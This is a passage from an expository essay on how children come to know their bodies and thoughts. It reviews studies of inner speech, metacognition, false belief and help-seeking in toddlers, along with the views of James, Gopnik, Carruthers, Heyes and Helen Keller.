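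A baby with KS's condition who showed no sign of an inborn body map would damage the innate-body view, especially Meltzoff's claim that sight and touch share such a map. She would look at her own hand as she looked at anyone else's until she had spent months watching it move as she intended. Melzack could answer that the map was present but needed sensation to activate it. But a map that stays inactive until experience supplies its contents would be very hard to distinguish from a learned one.

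## When children become aware of their own thoughts

Mirrors, phantom limbs and crossed feet provide evidence about how people come to know their bodies. Defenders of the learned-correlation view also hope to explain how children discover that they think. Correlation is harder to find here, because a baby can watch and feel its hand move, but nobody can watch or feel the thought that seven is an odd number. If children learn about their thoughts from bodily sensations, some sensation has to accompany the thoughts.

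### What sensation could go with a thought?

Intentions are the most obvious kind of thought to start with. When a girl decides to reach for a cup, she nearly always feels her arm stretch out, much as commands and sensations go together in Woźniak's account of the fetus. But a brain can use this correlation without the person being aware of the intention. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) describe how, when an unseen force pushes someone's reaching hand slightly off course, the person corrects the movement without noticing. Their brain responds to the difference between where the hand should be and where it is, but they learn nothing about their own mind.

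Three-year-olds know something about their own intentions. *Cognitive Development*, a review of research on what children know about the mind (Flavell, 1999), describes a study by Thomas Shultz in which three-year-olds stumbled over a tongue twister and said they had not meant to say it wrong. But if someone tries to get one thing and by chance gets something nicer, three-year-olds do not recognise that the person meant to get the first thing, as children of four or five do. The younger children may notice only whether a result is welcome, without thinking about the intention separately.

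Inner speech, the words people say to themselves in their heads, is a more promising case. When a boy doing a puzzle says "now the blue one" aloud, he hears the words and feels his tongue and lips form them. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that such talk gradually becomes silent inner speech. If the brain still predicts how the words would sound and feel, a silent thought would come with something like a sensation. Different sentences feel different to say, so the sensation could indicate both that the boy is thinking and what he is thinking.

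However, Flavell reports that preschoolers seem largely unaware of their inner speech and may not know that people can talk silently. Adults sometimes report thoughts without words. In 2008 the psychologists Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers that went off at random, and asked what had been in their minds just before each beep. The students reported inner speech about a quarter of the time, and a definite thought without words, images or other symbols about a fifth of the time. If those reports are accurate, people can be aware of a thought without feeling that they are saying it.

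Some thoughts affect the heart and lungs. A boy remembers a dog that once chased him, and his heart races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his heart races in 60 of every 100 moments when he has a frightening thought and in 10 of every 100 when he does not. The contingency is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is easily enough to learn from. But suppose he has such thoughts in only one moment out of a hundred. Most of the time when his heart races, he will be running about or excited:

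P(frightening thought, given a racing heart) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.06

If he took a racing heart as a sign that he was thinking something frightening, he would be wrong about 94 times in 100.

Children also connect thoughts with feelings rather late. *Development of Children's Understanding of Connections Between Thinking and Feeling* reports that when someone's mood changed suddenly for no visible reason, five-year-olds, unlike eight-year-olds, seldom suggested that the person had thought of something. The five-year-olds also tended not to realise that people might cheer themselves up by thinking of something happy. Children talk about thoughts from about the age of three, so they probably don't first discover their thoughts through their feelings.

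A more basic difficulty, similar to the argument from circularity, is that a brain that has already registered a thought does not need a sensation to detect it. Someone who thinks self-consciousness is learned can again reply that the brain may register a thought before the child is aware of it, and that the link to a sensation produces the awareness. But no awareness follows in the case of the reaching hand, so they still have to explain what else awareness requires.

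### The feelings in William James's head and throat

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James looked for the part of himself that seemed most truly his own, the part that welcomes some ideas and rejects others. Whenever he caught it at work, all he could distinctly feel was some bodily process, usually in his head. When he pictured something, he felt shifting pressures in his eyeballs. When he tried to remember or reflect, his eyes seemed to roll outwards and upwards, as he believed they did in sleep. His throat closed when he hesitated over an idea and opened when the doubt passed. The air moving through his throat and nose was a strong ingredient in the feeling of agreeing. Mental effort tightened his brow and jaw.

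James concluded that his own innermost self consisted mainly of these motions. He found introspection too hard to claim that it consisted of nothing else, and he accepted that other people might be different. But if they were like him, what people take for a feeling of mental activity would really be a feeling of bodily activity that most of them have overlooked.

A 2003 experiment suggests that such movements can at least affect how confident people are in their own thoughts. Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty told students they were testing headphones and asked them to nod or shake their heads while listening to an argument. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so. Students who heard a weak argument were presumably thinking of objections, and nodding seems to have made them more confident in those objections.

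James's report still supports the learned-correlation view only modestly. He already knew that he was thinking and searched for a feeling that went with it, whereas a child would have to start with the feeling and discover the thought. He also could have told little about what he was thinking from the feelings he found, since his throat would presumably open the same way whether he agreed that Paris is in France or that it was time for supper. KS, the woman who has never felt her body, can probably feel few of these motions, yet she can discuss her own abilities. Researchers could ask her whether agreeing with something feels like anything.

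### What young children report about their thinking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a means of learning about one's current, or perhaps very recent, mental states. The simplest way to find out whether children can introspect is to ask them what they were just thinking. In 1995, John Flavell, Frances Green and Eleanor Flavell published experiments designed to make the task as easy as possible for children. In one, they asked five-year-olds to think silently about which room at home they kept their toothbrush in. Immediately afterwards, many of the children said they had not been thinking. Many of those who said they had been thinking mentioned neither a toothbrush nor a bathroom.

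According to Flavell's review, preschoolers know that thinking happens inside the head and that people can think about absent or unreal things. But they don't realise that thinking goes on nearly all the time. They often attribute no mental activity to someone who is sitting quietly and waiting, and they don't even assume that a person who is reading must be thinking. They make the opposite mistake about sleep. In one study, 61 per cent of five-year-olds claimed that people who are deeply asleep and not dreaming know that they are asleep, compared with 39 per cent of seven-year-olds, 28 per cent of eight-year-olds and 11 per cent of adults.

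Perhaps, then, a five-year-old is aware of the thought about the toothbrush but does not count it as thinking. A child who takes "thinking" to mean working hard at a puzzle might not apply the word to picturing the bathroom. A 1998 study by David Estes, which Flavell mentions as an exception to the general pattern, makes this more plausible. Children aged four to six played a computer game in which they judged whether two pictures at different angles matched. Many explained that they had turned one of the pictures round in their minds, and those who did also tended to take longer when the angle was greater, as would be expected if they were really turning it. Children may find it easier to notice a mental act they perform for a purpose than a thought that passes through their heads.

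Children also misremember what they used to believe. In a well-known experiment, a researcher shows a child a candy box and asks what is in it. The child says "candy", looks inside and finds crayons. The researcher then asks what another child would expect to find. A five-year-old answers "candy", while a three-year-old typically answers "crayons". The three-year-old also claims to have thought, and even said, from the beginning that the box held crayons. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington reported this mistake children make about their own earlier belief. Four- and five-year-olds make a related mistake when they insist that they have always known a fact they learned only minutes earlier.

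This could be a failure of memory or self-control rather than of introspection. *Self ascriptions* points out that children often have to suppress what they think now to report a past attitude, which is difficult before the age of three or four. They might therefore be aware of each belief while holding it but be unable to report it later. That would explain the candy box result, but not Flavell's finding that preschoolers are also bad at identifying what they are currently thinking.

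### Toddlers who ask for help

All these tests require children to talk about thoughts. *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) reports a test in which children only had to point or look. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes in front of a 20-month-old infant, and a curtain then covered the boxes for 3 to 12 seconds. In some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. After the delay, the infant pointed to a box and received the toy if the choice was right.

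Before the test, 40 infants learned that if they looked at their parent instead of pointing, the parent would push the correct box forward. Another 40 did not learn this. When the infants who could ask for help chose a box themselves, they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the others. The difference remained in trials where the infants had seen the toy being hidden (69 against 57 per cent).

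Infants who could ask for help made fewer wrong choices than those who could not, but about as many right ones. If they had asked at random, they would have made fewer right choices too. They also asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen the hiding place. This pattern is the best evidence in the study, although the analysis of when infants asked covers only 21 of them. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask never did, and the researchers excluded another 51 infants, most often because they would not point during training.

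Goupil and colleagues argue that the infants had not merely learned to associate difficult trials with help, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask more often as the session went on. Infants without the training did not look at their parents more in the harder trials, so turning to a parent was not just what infants do when nothing comes to mind. But the trained infants had practised asking for help twice, both times when they could not know where the toy was. They could have learned then to look at the parent whenever they felt no inclination to choose either box. They would feel the same way when they forgot where the toy was, and could look at the parent without thinking "I don't know".

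The study therefore shows that an infant's brain registers when information is missing and can use this to guide the infant's behavior. Bees, rats and monkeys also avoid difficult choices or look for more information. Goupil and colleagues go further and suggest that the infants consciously experienced their uncertainty, because they communicated it to someone else. That inference is weaker, since a newborn communicates its hunger by crying without needing to know that it is hungry.

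### Three-year-olds who admit that they don't know

Metacognition means monitoring and thinking about one's own mental states. The toddlers' behaviour is an implicit form of it, whereas saying "I don't know" and meaning it is explicit. Three-year-olds can already say this correctly when they have no idea what is in a box. But if they know that one of several toys went in and did not see which, children up to about the age of six tend to name one of the toys and claim to know.

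Gareth Evans suggested that people report their own beliefs by considering the world rather than examining their minds, which fits this mistake. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky. A child asked "Do you know which animal is in the box?" could similarly try to answer "Which animal is in the box?" The child would then say no if nothing comes to mind, but yes if "lion" comes to mind because the lion was one of the possible animals. Looking outwards also explains the candy box, because a child who considers the box to work out what they used to think will answer "crayons".

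*Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) reports that three-year-olds were much better at judging whether they knew something when someone needed the answer. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left the room. The child sat either at a clear window in the box or at a side where they couldn't see the animal. A partner who would win a sticker for naming the animal then asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" In a final version, there was no partner, and the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question. The table shows how often children said they did not know.

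| | Could see the toy | Could not see which toy |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds, partner asks, blurry window | 2% | 81% |
| 5-year-olds, partner asks, blurry window | 6% | 61% |
| 3-year-olds, partner asks, solid wall | 3% | 63% |
| 3-year-olds, experimenter asks, solid wall | 5% | 45% |

In two earlier studies without a partner, three-year-olds admitted their ignorance only 22 and 30 per cent of the time. With a partner, about 90 per cent of the correct admissions came in response to the first question, so the children were not simply changing their answer because someone had asked twice. They could evidently tell a guess from something they knew, which takes more than checking whether an answer comes to mind.

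It is less clear that the partner made the difference. The gap between 63 and 45 per cent could be chance, and the children did unusually well even without a partner. In the warm-up for the games with a partner, the researchers had also let the children know that it was all right not to know. Perhaps children in older experiments knew that they were guessing but assumed that the adult wanted an answer. The five-year-olds also did worse than the three-year-olds, which is odd. Whatever explains the results, they make it hard to maintain that children become explicitly aware of their own ignorance only at school age.

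### Do people interpret their thoughts or perceive them?

Gopnik argued in 1993 that children build a theory of how minds work by trying to explain what people do, and then apply it to themselves as well as to others. In her view, this is why three-year-olds are wrong both about what another child will think is in the candy box and about what they themselves had thought was in it. She concluded that most people's feeling that they know their own thoughts directly, and have to work out only other people's, is an illusion. It resembles an expert chess player's feeling of simply seeing that a position is lost.

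Gopnik's argument depends on children coming to understand their own thoughts and other people's at the same age, and the evidence on this conflicts. A 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies by Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson found that children did about equally well with their own false beliefs and with other people's. According to *Inside Loops* (2007), children recognise other people's false beliefs at three or four and their own a year or two later. By contrast, Gonzales, Fabricius and Kupfer (2018), in *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development*, found that the 236 children they tested could report what they themselves saw or knew roughly seven months before they could do the same for someone else.

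If children had direct inner access to their own mental states, they should understand their own before other people's, and Gonzales and colleagues found that they do. The psychologist Paul Harris thinks that children are aware of their own mental states and work out what others think by imagining themselves in the other person's place. But children could also report their own knowledge first because it takes less work. In an earlier study, Gonzales (2015) used a task in which either the child or someone else looks into one of two boxes, and the child has to report what that person knows. Children can usually answer correctly about themselves by trying to remember what was in the box, but to answer about someone else they have to keep track of who looked where. Evans would therefore expect a seven-month lead even if nobody has direct inner access to their own mental states.

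The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Gopnik that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, but thinks that the capacity to interpret minds is innate. On his view, people also understand themselves through a mental faculty that evolved for understanding others. This faculty has access to what a person perceives, including their bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but it has to infer their judgements and decisions, which it does too fast for them to notice.

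Carruthers relies heavily on cases in which people are sincerely wrong about their own minds. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Defenders of inner access reply that the shoppers knew which pair they liked but were mistaken about why they had chosen it, and that nobody ever claimed people could perceive the reasons for their choices.

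Split-brain patients are more of a problem for inner access. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of one patient's brain, he stood up. Asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The word had not reached the left half, which normally controls speech, so he apparently made up an intention and reported it without any sense of guessing. A defender of inner access can still say that people normally perceive their intentions and fall back on interpretation when something has gone wrong. Carruthers answers that if people can't tell whether they are perceiving or interpreting, their sense of direct access is no evidence that they have it.

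Unlike the learned-correlation view, Carruthers's account requires the faculty to exist before bodily sensations can serve as evidence. The faculty can then use a tight throat or a silent sentence as evidence about one's own mind, much as it uses a frown as evidence about someone else's. An obvious objection is that an innate faculty should work earlier than this one seems to. Carruthers can reply that the tests demand a great deal of memory, language and self-control, and the new results with three-year-olds strengthen that reply. But three years is plenty of time to learn, so the results do not show that the faculty is innate.

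### Learning from other people to notice uncertainty

Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn explicit metacognition from each other, the way they learn to read. They accept that babies may inherit implicit metacognition, which could explain why Goupil's toddlers asked for help. But they argue that children learn from others how to tell feelings such as uncertainty apart from other feelings, work out what these feelings mean, and communicate them.

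The first of these skills is the most relevant to how children connect thoughts with sensations. A person who is unsure whether they have seen a bear needs to tell that uncertainty apart from fear of the bear, which bodily arousal can make difficult. In one experiment, briefly showing people a disgusted face while they made an unrelated visual judgement slightly changed their confidence in that judgement. In another study, beta blockers, drugs that may dampen signals of arousal, made people better at telling when they were right. This evidence suggests that bodily sensations can interfere with knowing one's own mind, and that some of what people learn is to discount them.

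According to Heyes and colleagues, adults help children become aware of their own thoughts, often without intending to. In a game of peek-a-boo, a baby is alternately sure and unsure where the adult's face is. The adult uses different words for the two situations, but the face's appearance and disappearance are both surprising, so the baby can learn that being surprised is different from being unsure. Parents who ask "Are you sure?" while building a tower with their child may be teaching the same distinction.

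People can learn how to interpret feelings about their own thinking, such as how easy a statement is to process. Adults normally judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to process. But after experimenters showed them easy statements that were false and difficult ones that were true, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In a randomised study, people who trained in meditation became better at judging their own memories than people who received advice on nutrition. Feedback on people's confidence judgements in a visual task also improved their confidence judgements in a memory task, so they had learned something that was not specific to the visual task.

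But the people in these experiments already knew that they had thoughts and could be wrong, so the training improved an existing awareness and doesn't show how it began. Heyes and colleagues admit that there is no direct evidence yet on whether culture also creates the basic ability to evaluate one's own thinking. Their best argument that it might is a comparison with reading. Skilled readers recognise words as effortlessly as if the ability were innate, but nobody inherits a faculty for reading. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* links explicit metacognition to the demands of conversation, in which people have to notice when they have not understood, and suggests that it spread through genes, cultural learning or, most likely, both.

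Researchers could test this account by encouraging a random half of a group of parents to talk about being sure and unsure while playing with their one-year-olds. Two years later, they could check which children admit they don't know which animal is in the box. If the encouraged parents' children did so earlier, and also became better at asking for help without words, the talk would have changed more than their vocabulary.

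### Helen Keller's memory of life before words

Helen Keller's account of her childhood is one of the few descriptions of a mind without language by someone who claimed to remember it. She wrote that she had felt anger, satisfaction and desire without knowing that she did. When she wanted ice cream, she tasted it on her tongue and felt the handle of the freezer turning in her hand. Then she made the sign for it, and her mother understood. "I 'thought' and desired in my fingers", she wrote. She also remembered that she never wrinkled her forehead to think, whereas James reported that mental effort tightened his brow.

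Helen Keller could learn associations. For example, after several soakings she ran to shut the window when she smelled rain, which she compared to an animal taking shelter. By her account, such learning never made her aware of herself, and she began to think only when she had learned what "I" and "me" meant. She concluded that "it was not the sense of touch that brought me knowledge". She might still have agreed with Condillac that touch can teach people that they have a body, while denying that it can teach them that they have a mind.

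However, Keller wrote this in her late twenties, after graduating from college, and her account uses ideas from the philosophy and religious writing she had read. She warned that what people suppose they thought as children may be very different from what they experienced. Some of her memories are also hard to reconcile with having had no thoughts. She recalled a dream in which something crept towards her through sharp grass, and wrote that its evil intention frightened her, although she had no word for intention at the time. If that memory is accurate, she could think about another creature's purpose before she had language, and if it is not, her other memories from those years are doubtful too.

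Keller's testimony is better evidence about inner speech. As a child, she talked to herself by spelling on her fingers. When she learned to speak, her inner speech moved to her lips, though people still often caught her spelling. So the sensations that accompany a thought in words depend on how the person learned to use words. Here, learning does seem to connect thoughts with bodily feelings. But Keller had to have something to express before she could spell it, and she had wanted ice cream long before anyone taught her the word.

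### One history or two?

Flavell describes a comparison in which deaf children whose hearing parents were not fluent in sign language did much worse on a test of understanding false beliefs than deaf children whose deaf parents signed fluently. Both groups could move, touch themselves and feel their hearts beat, but the first group couldn't talk as easily with their families, which seems to be what held them back. If children came to know their thoughts in the same way as their bodies, the two groups should have made similar progress. The comparison is only indirect evidence about introspection, because children in such tests are mostly asked what somebody else believes, and they need language to answer.

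The ages also suggest that children's awareness of their bodies and awareness of their thoughts develop separately. Babies match the sight and feel of their own legs at five months, and many toddlers recognise themselves in a mirror before they are two. Children start to report what they know at about three, but many still cannot report a passing thought at five, years after they have learned to control and recognise their bodies. The delay may only reflect how the brain matures, but it counts against the idea that connecting its commands to its body with its sensations is enough for a child to discover that it thinks. Even Woźniak believes that a child needs other people to form an abstract idea of itself.

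Children seem mostly to learn about thoughts and sensations separately before they connect them. For example, a six-year-old who already knows she is worried about a spelling test can learn that her stomach pain comes with the worry. She could hardly have learned from the pain alone that she was worried, or what she was worried about.

Uncertainty is the most likely exception, because a toddler who has forgotten where a toy is may feel something in its body before it has a concept of not knowing. Researchers could test this by repeating Goupil's experiment while recording the toddlers' heartbeats and pupil size. If the toddlers asked for help mainly when their bodies reacted, and those who reacted more strongly went on to say "I don't know" at a younger age, then at least one kind of self-knowledge would have developed from a bodily signal. If bodily reactions were unrelated to both behaviors,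 the learned-correlation view could explain little about how children become aware of their thoughts.
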